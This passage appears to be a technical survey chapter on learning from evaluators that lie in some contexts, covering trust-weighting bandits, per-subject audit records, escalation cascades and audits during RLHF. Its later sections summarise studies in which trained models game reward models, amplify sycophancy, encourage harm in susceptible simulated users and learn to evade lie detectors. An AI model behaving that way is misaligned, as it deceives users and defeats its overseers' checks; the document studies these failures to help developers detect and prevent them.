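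2. *Choose an action.* For each action it calculates an expected reward, $x^\top A_a^{-1} b_a$, and adds a bonus, $c\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$, which is large if it has rarely tried that action in similar contexts. It takes the action with the highest total.
3. *Collect the scores.* Each evaluator gives the action a score $y_m$.
4. *Audit, with a small probability.* An audit returns $z = 1$ if the action was good and 0 if it wasn't. An evaluator gets a grade $g_m$ of 1 if its score was close to $z$ and 0 otherwise. The learner then takes a small step, $\phi_m \leftarrow \phi_m + \eta\,(g_m - \hat w_m)\,x$.
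5. *Add the feedback.* The learner adds $(\sum_m \hat w_m)\,xx^\top$ to $A_a$ and $(\sum_m \hat w_m y_m)\,x$ to $b_a$, so a score counts in proportion to the trust in its evaluator.

Suppose a system can answer questions on the contested subject by repeating a popular claim or by giving the correct official figure, and the six raters mark its answers. The context is $(1,0)$ for a routine question and $(0,1)$ for a contested one, so the matrix formulas reduce to fractions. If an action's scores on contested questions have total trust weight $W$ and weighted sum $S$, its expected reward is $S/(1+W)$ and its bonus, with $c = 1$, is $1/\sqrt{1+W}$. The extra 1 in each formula keeps the estimates conservative when there are few scores.

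| Action | $W$ | $S$ | Expected reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the popular claim | 8 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Give the official figure | 3 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The learner gives the official figure. Its expected reward is lower, but the learner has less data on it, so the bonus is larger.

Suppose earlier audits have brought the trust scores on contested questions to 0.8 for each honest rater and 0.2 for each liar. The three honest raters mark the official figure right and the three liars mark it wrong. Their ratings add $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ to $S$ and 3 to $W$, so the expected reward of giving the official figure rises from 0.40 to $4.0/7$, or 0.57. If the learner had trusted all six raters at 0.5, the expected reward would have risen only to 0.44.

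If the learner also audits this answer, it finds the answer was good. With $\eta = 0.5$, trust in the honest raters rises from 0.80 to 0.82 and trust in the liars falls from 0.20 to 0.18. The steps are small because the predictions were already close. A liar for whom the learner had no prior information would start at 0.5 and reach 0.2 after about eight failed audits on contested questions. Trust on routine questions doesn't change, because it depends on the other number in each list.

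### The two mistakes a learner can make about trust

Ghasemi and Crowley prove a lemma comparing two mistakes a learner can make, trusting a liar and ignoring an honest source. Suppose an action is worth 0.9, two honest evaluators report 0.9 on average, and a liar reports 0.1. A learner that trusts all three equally arrives at an average of 0.63, and more rounds only make it more certain of that value. A learner that ignores the liar and, wrongly, one of the honest evaluators still arrives at 0.9, but needs twice as many rounds to reach the same precision. In general, if the learner keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the honest scores, its regret grows as $d\sqrt{T/\rho}$, so keeping a quarter of them doubles the regret. When in doubt, setting trust too low therefore does less harm than setting it too high.

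The lemma also states that false trust makes regret grow in proportion to $T$. This is too strong, because it happens only if the bias changes which action looks best. Suppose the learner fully trusts one honest evaluator and one yes-man who scores every action 1. Actions worth 0.9 and 0.4 then get averages of 0.95 and 0.70. Both estimates are too high, but the learner still picks the better action and incurs no regret.

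Because $\sigma$ never reaches zero, every liar also keeps some influence. With trust scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the official figure in the example averages 0.65 and the popular claim 0.35, which is the right order. But if the three honest raters faced nine liars instead of three, each with a trust score of 0.2, the order would reverse.

The learner also never revises the weight of an old score. If all the trust parameters start at zero, every evaluator begins with a trust score of 0.5, and the popular claim averages 0.575 against 0.425 for the official figure. Suppose the learner repeats the popular claim on 100 contested questions before it has learned anything from the audits, and the trust scores then jump to 0.8 and 0.2. The popular claim now averages 0.35 on new questions, but its overall average takes another 200 contested questions to fall to 0.425. The bonus for the less familiar action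 would shorten this delay. A developer who stores the individual scores can avoid most of the delay by recalculating all the weights whenever the trust scores change.

### What the regret bound promises

The revised paper proves that, with high probability, latent regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}} + d\sqrt{T} + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}\,T,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The audit rate is $p$, the number of features is $d$, and $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension of the family of lying regions.

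The first term is the regret from learning where each evaluator lies. It grows if the regions can have more complicated shapes and shrinks if audits are more frequent. The second is the usual regret from learning a linear reward formula, which the learner would incur even if every evaluator were honest. The third comes from the small errors the developer agreed to tolerate. Because those errors never stop, this term grows in proportion to $T$, and a tolerance of 0.1 allows regret of order 500 over 5,000 rounds. The bound in the paper's first version omitted $p$, so it would have been the same for an audit rate of one in a million as for one in ten.

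With 20 features, half-spaces as lying regions and 5% audits, the first two terms come to about 1,450 and 1,410 after 5,000 rounds. Their sum is more than half of the most any learner could lose. The bound is therefore useful for understanding how regret grows with $T$, $d$ and $p$, but not much help in estimating its size in a particular application.

Ghasemi and Crowley describe the dependence on audits as matching their two-world theorem, which shows that some audits are necessary. The rates are different, though. If the disputed region holds a share $\mu$ of the cases, it takes $1/(p\mu)$ rounds on average for an audit to land there. Until then the learner loses at least $\tfrac12\Delta\mu$ per round in the worse world. Multiplying the two gives an unavoidable loss of

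$$\frac{\Delta}{2p},$$

which is 5 when $\Delta = 0.5$ and $p = 0.05$. It doesn't grow with $T$, whereas the first term of the upper bound does. A worst case in which the reward gap shrinks as $T$ grows might bring the rates together if audits are noisy, but Ghasemi and Crowley don't prove one. The upper bound may also be loose. Their first version notes that if the lying region really belongs to the assumed family and the audits are free of noise, the number of mistakes about trust can grow with only the logarithm of $T$.

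The proof also assumes that, in every context, an audit gives an evaluator the correct grade more than half the time. The algorithm can easily violate this assumption, because the trust function accepts a context only if the evaluator is nearly right about every action, while an audit tests only the action the learner took. An evaluator that is honest about four actions and lies about a fifth should therefore fail, but it passes whenever the learner takes one of the four. If the learner takes all five equally often, 80% of the audits in that context give the evaluator the wrong grade.

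How much harm this does depends on the direction of the lie. If an evaluator overrates an action, the learner will favor it, and an audit can then expose the lie. If the evaluator underrates the best action, the learner may stop taking it, and audits of the other actions will never test the false score. Where the developer can check an answer the system didn't give, occasionally auditing a randomly chosen alternative would solve this.

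### What the simulation shows

The simulation had 20 features, five actions and ten evaluators: two honest ones, three that lied in one half-space, and five yes-men. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100. A learner that used the median of the scores had a regret of more than 1,900, considerably worse than one that used the plain average. Ghasemi and Crowley also added their trust scores to Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward formula at random each round and takes the best action under it. That version had a regret of about 750.

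They also varied the audit rate. The method failed below 1%, which is 50 audits over 5,000 rounds, very few for learning 20 numbers per evaluator. From about 5% (250 audits) upwards, more audits made little difference. Regret after 5,000 rounds grew in proportion to the number of features, which they varied from 10 to 100.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than the phrase "80% adversarial" suggests. Suppose the three liars share a half-space. In the half where they tell the truth, five of the ten evaluators report the true reward $R$ and the other five report about 1, so the average score is

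$$0.5 + 0.5R,$$

which rises with the true reward. An action worth 0.9 averages 0.95 and one worth 0.4 averages 0.70. The average falls with the true reward only in the other half, where the same two actions get 0.71 and 0.76. Even there, the yes-men don't favour one action over another, so the liars outnumber the honest evaluators by three to two on the question of which action is better.

Fitting one linear formula per action to both halves also helps the learner. If the contexts are spread evenly around the boundary, the formula has no constant term, and the learner tries every action equally often throughout, a liar's truthful and inverted scores cancel out. The yes-men's scores are the same for every action, so only the honest evaluators' scores affect the ranking, and even the plain average would rank the actions correctly in both halves. In the simulation, the plain average still lost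 reward steadily, perhaps because a learner soon stops trying all the actions evenly.

It is also unclear how much the evaluators contributed. The revised paper lists a learner that uses only the audits among its baselines, but its text reports no result for it. At a 5% audit rate, that learner would have 250 direct observations of the truth to estimate 100 coefficients, 20 for each action, and it might do fairly well. There is some theoretical reason to expect the evaluators to help, because learning from audits alone should give regret of order $d\sqrt{T/p}$, about four times the first term of the bound when $d = 20$. Without the missing result, though, readers cannot tell whether the untrusted feedback was worth collecting.

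It would also be useful to compare CESA-LinUCB with a single trust score per evaluator. The first version compared it with the mean and the median, but not with Ghasemi and Crowley's earlier method. In this simulation the liars are wrong in half of the contexts, so the honest evaluators have the best overall records, and a single score might have been enough. A harder test would use liars with better overall records than the honest evaluators, like those among the six raters.

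The trust scores are weak evidence that the learner found the boundary. The honest evaluators held 60–80% of the total weight, the yes-men held about 15%, and the first version reports that the liars' weights overlapped with the yes-men's. If these are the groups' shares of the total, a perfect learner would have given the liars an average of 30%, assuming the halves are equally common. The three liars would hold 60% in the half where they are truthful, because each deserves as much trust there as an honest evaluator, and none in the other half. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that the overlap arose because the liars were often in their lying regions, but it would also appear if the learner had mostly treated them as bad everywhere.

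The yes-men's low weights are puzzling for a different reason. A yes-man's audit record should improve as the learner does, yet the weights stayed low, perhaps because the simulated audits gave more information than a plain yes or no.

As of October 2026, CESA-LinUCB seems to have no public code or independent replication. Its main advantage over simpler methods is that nobody has to list the subjects in advance. It suits a developer who has a few dozen measurable features, a steady supply of audits, and reason to think that a flat boundary roughly separates the contexts where an evaluator lies from those where it is honest.

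### Separate records for each subject

If the developer can name the subjects, the simplest alternative is to keep a separate audit record for each evaluator on each subject. These records are very short at first. A common remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate from a short record towards a more stable number until enough evidence has accumulated.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied shrinkage for AI agents that perform tasks. A program checks each result, so nobody lies, but the problem is still to estimate many accuracies from few checks. To estimate an agent's accuracy on one skill, Xia and Wang also count its results on related skills, but at a reduced rate. At a rate of 0.1, ten results on a related skill count as much as one on the skill itself. A rate of 0 keeps the skills separate, and a rate of 1 across all skills gives one global score.

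One simulation had 12 agents and four skills. With one result per agent and skill, the agent chosen for each skill fell short of the best one by 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 with separate records. Borrowing's advantage disappeared as results accumulated. When the agents were much alike, a global score was good enough.

On real data, the gain from treating skills separately was small. Xia and Wang used published results from 14 agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate phone-style apps. Choosing the best agent for each app gave a success rate of 54.2%, compared with 48.8% for the single best agent. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the average score improved by only 0.01. They seem to have chosen the agents and measured the gain on the same results, which would make these gains slightly too high.

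Borrowing is a poor idea for the six raters. Suppose the developer has audited a liar on 40 routine answers, of which 38 were correct, and two contested ones, both wrong. At a borrowing rate of 0.1, the estimated accuracy on contested answers is

$$\frac{0 + 0.1 \times 38}{2 + 0.1 \times 40} = 63\%.$$

The liar's excellent routine record keeps the estimate above one half until the liar fails a few more audits. After five wrong marks in five contested audits, the estimate is 42%. Xia and Wang also tested a version that borrows only between skills on which the same agents tend to do well. Among the six raters, the best on routine answers are the worst on contested ones, so that version would not borrow at all if the developer already had enough audits to see the pattern.

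A safer choice is to shrink each subject's record towards 50%, for instance by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After two wrong marks, the liar's estimate is then 25%. An evaluator with no record on a subject starts at 50%, which gives it no weight in a log-odds vote. This will sometimes waste an honest evaluator's marks, but trusting a liar would do more harm. Borrowing also lets a source earn trust on an easily checked subject and have it count elsewhere. Xia and Wang could limit this only by refusing to borrow for agents with no record on the skill in question.

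When there are only a few named subjects, keeping a separate record for each, with this kind of shrinkage, is probably the best place to start. This requires no assumption about the shape of the region where a source lies, and the developer can see which audits support each estimate.

### Specialists and reversed copies

Sometimes a developer can name many features that might matter, such as the subject, the user's opinion and the stakes, but doesn't know which of them do. Keeping a separate record for every combination would leave too few audits for each. *Using and Combining Predictors That Specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) offers a way around this by using "specialists", which are experts that give advice on some cases and abstain on the rest.

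To apply the idea here, the developer turns each rater into several specialists, such as "rater 4 on contested answers" and "rater 4 when the user agrees with the answer". On each case:

1. The specialists whose condition holds are awake, and the others sleep.
2. The awake specialists vote, each with its own weight.
3. If the developer audits the case, each awake specialist's weight shrinks by a factor of $\exp(-\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is its loss.
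4. The developer rescales the awake weights so that their total is the same as before the audit. The sleeping specialists' weights stay as they were.

The last step keeps a specialist's weight unchanged on cases where it gave no advice. The method's guarantee compares the learner with the best fixed mixture of specialists, counting only the cases where they gave advice.

Six raters and two subjects make 12 specialists. After 100 random audits, about 90 of the audited answers will have been routine and ten contested. On the routine answers, a liar makes 4.5 mistakes on average and an honest rater makes 18, so with $\eta = 0.5$ the liar typically has about 850 times the honest rater's weight there. On contested answers, the honest rater has about 40 times the liar's weight. If each rater had a single weight, the liar would have 20 times the honest rater's weight on both subjects.

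The same method can reverse a liar's marks. *Trust Issues* studies a related problem by extending a task about learning from other people to cases where their choices are negatively correlated with what the learner wants. Here, the developer adds a reversed copy of each specialist, which always gives the opposite mark. On contested answers, a liar's reversed copy is correct 95% of the time, so it soon gains weight. The table shows the accuracy of the weighted vote after 100 random audits with typical results.

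| Method | Routine answers | Contested answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per rater | 99.3% | 0.7% | 89.4% |
| One specialist per rater and subject | 99.3% | 89.6% | 98.3% |
| The same, with reversed copies | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

CESA-LinUCB can only ignore a liar, but a small change would let it reverse a liar's right-or-wrong marks. If its trust score were the probability that a mark is correct, $\phi_m \cdot x$ would be the log-odds weight for that mark. This weight would be negative for a liar on a contested answer, so the mark would count in reverse.

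Reversing a rater's marks is worth the risk only with direct evidence from the region where they would be reversed. Suppose a developer considers three possibilities equally likely for a rater on a contested subject: 95% accuracy, guessing, and 5% accuracy. If three audits all find the rater wrong, the chance that it is 5% accurate rises to about 87%. A fourth wrong mark raises it to 93%. Reversed copies suit a model judge that the developer controls and doesn't update. With people, who might notice the reversal, leaving the copies out and accepting 89.6% is safer.

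### Sending doubtful cases to somebody else

These methods produce a verdict on every case. A developer can also let the evaluators decide only the cases they handle well and pass the rest on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this with a cascade of model judges. A cheap judge evaluates each case first, and a stronger one evaluates it only if the cheap judge isn't confident enough. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

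To measure confidence, they ask a judge the same question several times, each time showing it a few example judgements from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities it gives. To set the threshold, they use about 500 cases with human labels:

1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Among the labelled cases above the threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people, and calculate an upper confidence limit for that rate.
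3. If the limit is below the permitted rate, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

The calibration has a 90% chance of working, and if it does, the verdicts are guaranteed to agree with human judgement at the chosen rate, say 85%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85%, the cascade judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 made fewer than a fifth of those judgements. The models are now old, but the procedure works with any judge whose confidence helps predict its accuracy. People also disagreed more on the cases where the judges abstained, agreeing with the majority 82% of the time, compared with 90% on the others.

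A context-dependent liar can defeat this safeguard by being confident when it is wrong. Suppose a judge has such a liar's error rates and is equally confident on every subject. Its overall accuracy is 86%, so it would normally pass a test for 80% accuracy that uses 500 correct labels. It would then decide every case itself, including the contested ones, where it is right 5% of the time. Jung and colleagues' guarantee would still hold, because it covers the average over all the cases judged. The guarantee also covers only whether the judge agrees with people, not whether its judgments are true.

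Calibrating each subject separately fixes the averaging problem. Even a judge that makes no mistakes needs at least 11 labels on a subject to pass at a target of 80%, and at least 22 at a target of 90%. The liar would fail on the contested subject, so all of those cases would go to somebody else.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers are contested, and an expert who is always right charges $200 per case. Sending all 100 to the expert costs $20,000. The majority of the three honest raters would have got about ten of them wrong, so each error avoided costs nearly $2,000. Using the trust scores first is cheaper. Once audits have identified the honest raters on the contested subject, the developer can accept their verdict when all three agree. They agree on 52% of contested answers, and their shared verdict is correct 98.5% of the time. Sending only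 the other 48 answers to the expert costs $9,600 and removes nearly all of the errors, at about $1,000 each.

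## Checking again once a system trains on the feedback

A trust estimate describes how an evaluator handled the answers it saw during the audits. Training moves a system's answers towards whatever the evaluators overrate. An evaluator whose habits never change can therefore be wrong about a tenth of the system's answers before training and most of its answers afterwards.

### How a small region fills up

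Call a set of answers overpaid if evaluators score them higher than they deserve. Suppose 10% of a system's candidate answers are overpaid and always outscore the rest. A common way to use scores is best-of-$N$ selection, in which the system writes $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen answer avoids the overpaid region only if all $N$ candidates do, so it lands there with probability

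$$1 - 0.9^N.$$

When a system chooses among 16 candidates, 81% of the answers users receive can come from a region that holds only 10% of the candidates. An evaluator that misjudged only this region would be 90% accurate in an audit of the candidates, but 19% accurate on the answers users receive.

| Overpaid share of candidates | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
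| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |

Rare regions fill more slowly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training. It finds that how often a system's answers already exploit each of a judge's flaws is a better predictor of which flaw training will exploit than the judge's accuracy on a fixed test.

The kinds of answers that an evaluator scores too highly can be quite ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias part of a judge's score while the true reward stays flat or falls.

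### When training amplifies a rater's bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a system more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They start from the usual objective, which favours answers with high learned reward but penalises the system for moving far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Here $r$ is the answer's learned reward, and a larger $\beta$ gives reward more weight relative to staying close to the original model.

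Sort the possible answers to a prompt into those that endorse the false belief and those that correct it, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ in each group. Then

$$\text{odds of endorsing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

so the behaviour grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose a system gives false answers to 10% of contested questions and then trains on the six raters' combined score with $\beta = 5$.

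| How the developer combines the marks | Average score of a false answer minus that of a true one | False contested answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| All six count equally | +0.15 | 19% |
| One weight per rater, after 100 random audits | +0.83 | 88% |
| Separate trust on contested answers (0.8 and 0.2) | −0.30 | 2% |
| Honest raters only | −0.60 | Under 1% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift is tiny when the original model is almost certain of its answer. Strong pressure makes the shift larger. In the second row, training multiplies the odds of a false answer by about 63, so a false answer with an initial probability of one in 1,000 would reach about 6%.

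Under weak training pressure, only the average reward of each group of answers matters, but under strong pressure a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose half of the answers endorse a false belief, and 99% of those score 0 while the other 1% score 5. The other half correct the belief, and each scores 0.5. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.05, so a developer who compared only the averages would expect training to reduce the share of endorsing answers. With weak pressure ($\beta = 0.5$), that share does fall, from 50% to 46%, but with strong pressure ($\beta = 2$) it rises to 99%.

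The gap in average reward comes from the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model that can reproduce those choices exactly will favour endorsement if the average log-odds of choosing the endorsing answer over the correcting one is positive. This average can be negative even when raters choose the endorsing answer more than half the time. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction.

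This bias depends on what the user believes, so it can favour opposite answers to the same question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

They took factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer or objected to a right one. For each, they generated 64 answers endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-$N$ selection to ordinary answers. As $N$ grew, the system endorsed the mistake more often on those prompts and less often on the others. This is good evidence that the sign of the gap between the two average scores predicts whether endorsement becomes more or less frequent, although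 the main test used selection instead of retraining.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

This is the smallest penalty that stops the behaviour from growing. In the second row of the table it would be 0.83, and false contested answers would stay at 10%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all systems no more sycophantic than the original, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the system that training would otherwise have produced. They have not tested the correction. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit that detector's errors. The developer must also know which users hold false beliefs, which is hard to establish on a contested subject. Penalising all agreement would discourage the system from agreeing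 with users who are right.

### Predicting the evaluator instead of the truth

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a system that answers questions and earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. They call the evaluator's mistake "learnable" if, given what the system observes, the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept differs from the one most likely to be true. The most rewarding policy is then to give the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept. They prove that every sufficiently capable system will do this, and call such a system an evaluation simulator.

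Random mistakes don't have this effect, because truthful answers still get more reward on average when an evaluator is right 80% of the time. With two possible answers, a system can learn an evaluator's mistake only in cases where, given what the system can observe, the evaluator is wrong more than half the time.

A more capable system may therefore learn to tell lies that the evaluator rewards and a weaker system misses. Suppose an evaluator always sides with the user, and 40% of users are wrong about some political question. A system that cannot tell what a user believes does best by telling the truth, which the evaluator accepts 60% of the time. A system that can infer the user's belief from the wording of the question does best by agreeing with everyone.

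The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The system finds the policy with the highest expected reward. Real training only approximates this.
- The evaluator's verdict is the only source of reward.
- An answer affects nothing except its own score, and the best policy changes when circumstances change. These conditions come from an earlier theorem, which says that a sufficiently capable system must have learned an accurate model of its environment.
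- The system has enough information to work out the truth. The theorem's statement doesn't list this condition, but the proof uses it to conclude that the system is dishonest and not merely mistaken.

The most direct way to break the result is to change which answer pays. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a false contested answer outscores a true one. If the developer replaces the raters' score with the audited truth on a share $p$ of contested answers, true answers earn more on average once

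$$p > \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.$$

That means auditing 13% of contested answers when all six raters count equally, and 45% when the liars hold most of the weight. Fewer audits are needed if audited answers get extra weight in training. At a 5% audit rate, each audited answer would have to count about three times as much as an unaudited one in the first case and 16 times as much in the second. The system must not be able to tell which answers the developer will audit. If the auditors have predictable biases, the system can learn those instead.

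Removing all mistakes from the training feedback would not guarantee an honest system. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator is perfect in training but errs on some cases outside it, an honest system and an evaluation simulator can earn the same reward throughout training, so the developer could end up with either. This second theorem applies to training that favours neither system, and it doesn't give the probability of ending up with the simulator.

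Both theorems concern feedback on a system's behaviour, so feedback on its internal activity might avoid the problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models on problems where the answer sometimes could not be derived, and some learned to bluff. In ten runs that ended in bluffing, a probe fitted to the original model's internal activity still ranked a derivable problem above an underivable one 92–99% of the time. But the average score for underivable problems had risen above the probe's original cutoff, so that cutoff would usually have classified them as derivable. The problems were artificial, and it is an open question whether such a signal would survive if the developer trained on it.

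### Manipulating some users and not others

An experiment that predates these theorems produced a system that treated users differently depending on how they gave feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded good advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement, and each user's background information contained clues about which kind they were.

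Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned from their unreliable ratings to encourage harmful behaviour in them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed, this stopped the model from lying that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

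The users were simulated, the researchers had designed the users' feedback to reward harmful answers, and the models are old. The result showed that this kind of targeting was possible but didn't show that it was common. A system trained on paid raters usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it has less opportunity to target individuals.

Later work explains when targeting occurs. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) also trained models on simulated users, some of whom wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model mostly endorsed the users with this wish when the conversation stated it, but became more likely to endorse everyone when it was hidden. A paired test that varies only the user's wish might show no difference when the wish is hidden, so the developer should also compare the trained model with the original.

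A fixed list of susceptible users might miss people too. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance with manipulative messages varied with the framing, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects.

Feedback from real users has caused milder problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, found that people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. Models trained to predict those ratings therefore favoured flattery. The chatbots' developers judged these models unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers. This reduces the pressure towards flattery, but ranking can still favour flattering answers.

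### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether a detector that reads a model's internal activity can keep the model honest during training. In a typical prompt, an app's assistant knows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on a small set of answers with known labels and used it to help label the rest. A true answer earned 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2.

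If the detector caught each lie with the same probability $t$, a lie would be worth $2 - 3t$ on average, and lying would score better than telling the truth only if $t$ were below one third. Yet systems trained with GRPO, in which the model tries several answers and learns from their scores, became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the data. They had learned to tell the kinds of lie it missed. A detector can therefore also have a region where answers score higher than they should.

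Three factors made honesty more likely:

- A more sensitive detector. With one that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. With one that caught 57%, 93% were.
- Less exploration. Under DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, the share of lies stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.
- A stronger penalty for moving away from an honest original model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought deception close to zero.

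Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% and a separate detector that is not used in training. Their results cover one data set, models with up to 8 billion parameters, and simulated labellers. The rate also has to hold for the lies a system will tell in use, but the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on lies that models were trained to tell than on lies they were instructed to tell.

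### A procedure for checking during training

A developer can schedule the checks before training starts:

1. Every few updates, collect new answers from the current system to the prompts it trains on. Audit a random sample from each subject, plus some of the highest-scoring answers.
2. For each subject, compare the change in the evaluators' scores with the change in audited accuracy.
3. Use the new audits to update the trust estimates and, if there is one, the reward model.
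4. Stop using a source on a subject once it fails a rule set in advance.

The comparison has to be made separately for each subject. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on both subjects and trains with $\beta = 5$, using one weight per rater after 100 random audits.

| | Routine | Contested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' average score before training | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Evaluators' average score after training | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
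| Right answers before training | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right answers after training | 99.9% | 12% | 91% |

The evaluators' scores rise on both subjects, and so does the overall share of right answers, slightly. Overall accuracy therefore would not reveal the collapse, though five audits of contested answers probably would.

Training may also look normal when something is wrong. In the experiments in *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a fixed error in the reward reduced a system's true performance while training showed no sign of instability.

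When audits are scarce, a second reward model that plays no part in training can partly replace them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how, in 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues used the gap between the two models' scores to measure how far a system had exploited the reward model it was trained on. The gap doesn't reveal errors that both models share.

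Panels of judges have the same weakness. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a model trained on a panel's feedback still learns to refuse when the judges share a doubt. *Judging the Judges* (2026) recommends auditing the trained system separately. It also warns that discarding answers that judges disagree on could remove cases where one judge has correctly noticed a problem. Among the six raters, such a filter would discard most of the contested answers.

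Fixing one bias can create another, so each round should measure several biases. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026) penalised long answers during training. The answers became shorter, but the system also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They argue that tests of such fixes must include answers from the trained system, because a fix that works on the old answers can fail on the new ones.

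The boundary of an evaluator's trust region can appear to move although the evaluator hasn't changed. If the evaluator has always overrated one kind of answer, but the system rarely gave it, early audits will have placed the whole subject in the trust region. The developer can reuse those audits by weighting each audited answer by how much more often the new system gives answers of that kind. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies such weights when retraining a reward model, and reports that retraining every few updates was enough to improve clearly on the usual methods.

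Reweighting old audits can't fully replace doing new ones. In the best-of-16 example, the share of answers in the over-rewarded region rises from 10% to 81%, so each old audit in that region gets a weight of about 8 and each audit outside it gets about 0.2. A hundred old audits then give only about as much information as 15 new ones. If the old system never produced a certain kind of answer, reweighting can't supply the missing information.

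To decide when to stop using a rater, the developer can keep a score for each rater on each subject, starting at 1. Each wrong mark in an audit multiplies the score by 4.75, because a liar is 4.75 times as likely as an honest rater to mark a contested answer wrongly. Each correct mark divides it by 16. The score never drops below 1, so a long honest record can't offset a recent change. The developer stops using the rater on that subject when the score reaches 1,000, and five wrong marks in a row are enough to reach it. A liar from the example would get there after about six audits on average, while an honest rater would get there by bad luck only once in several thousand audits.

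At a 5% audit rate, it takes about 1,200 cases to collect six contested audits. Unless the developer audits contested answers more often, the system may train on many false marks before the rule takes effect. When a source fails, the developer should restore the last saved version of the system that passed its audits on that subject. If no remaining source passes, the developer should keep the subject out of training until there are enough audited answers to train on those alone.
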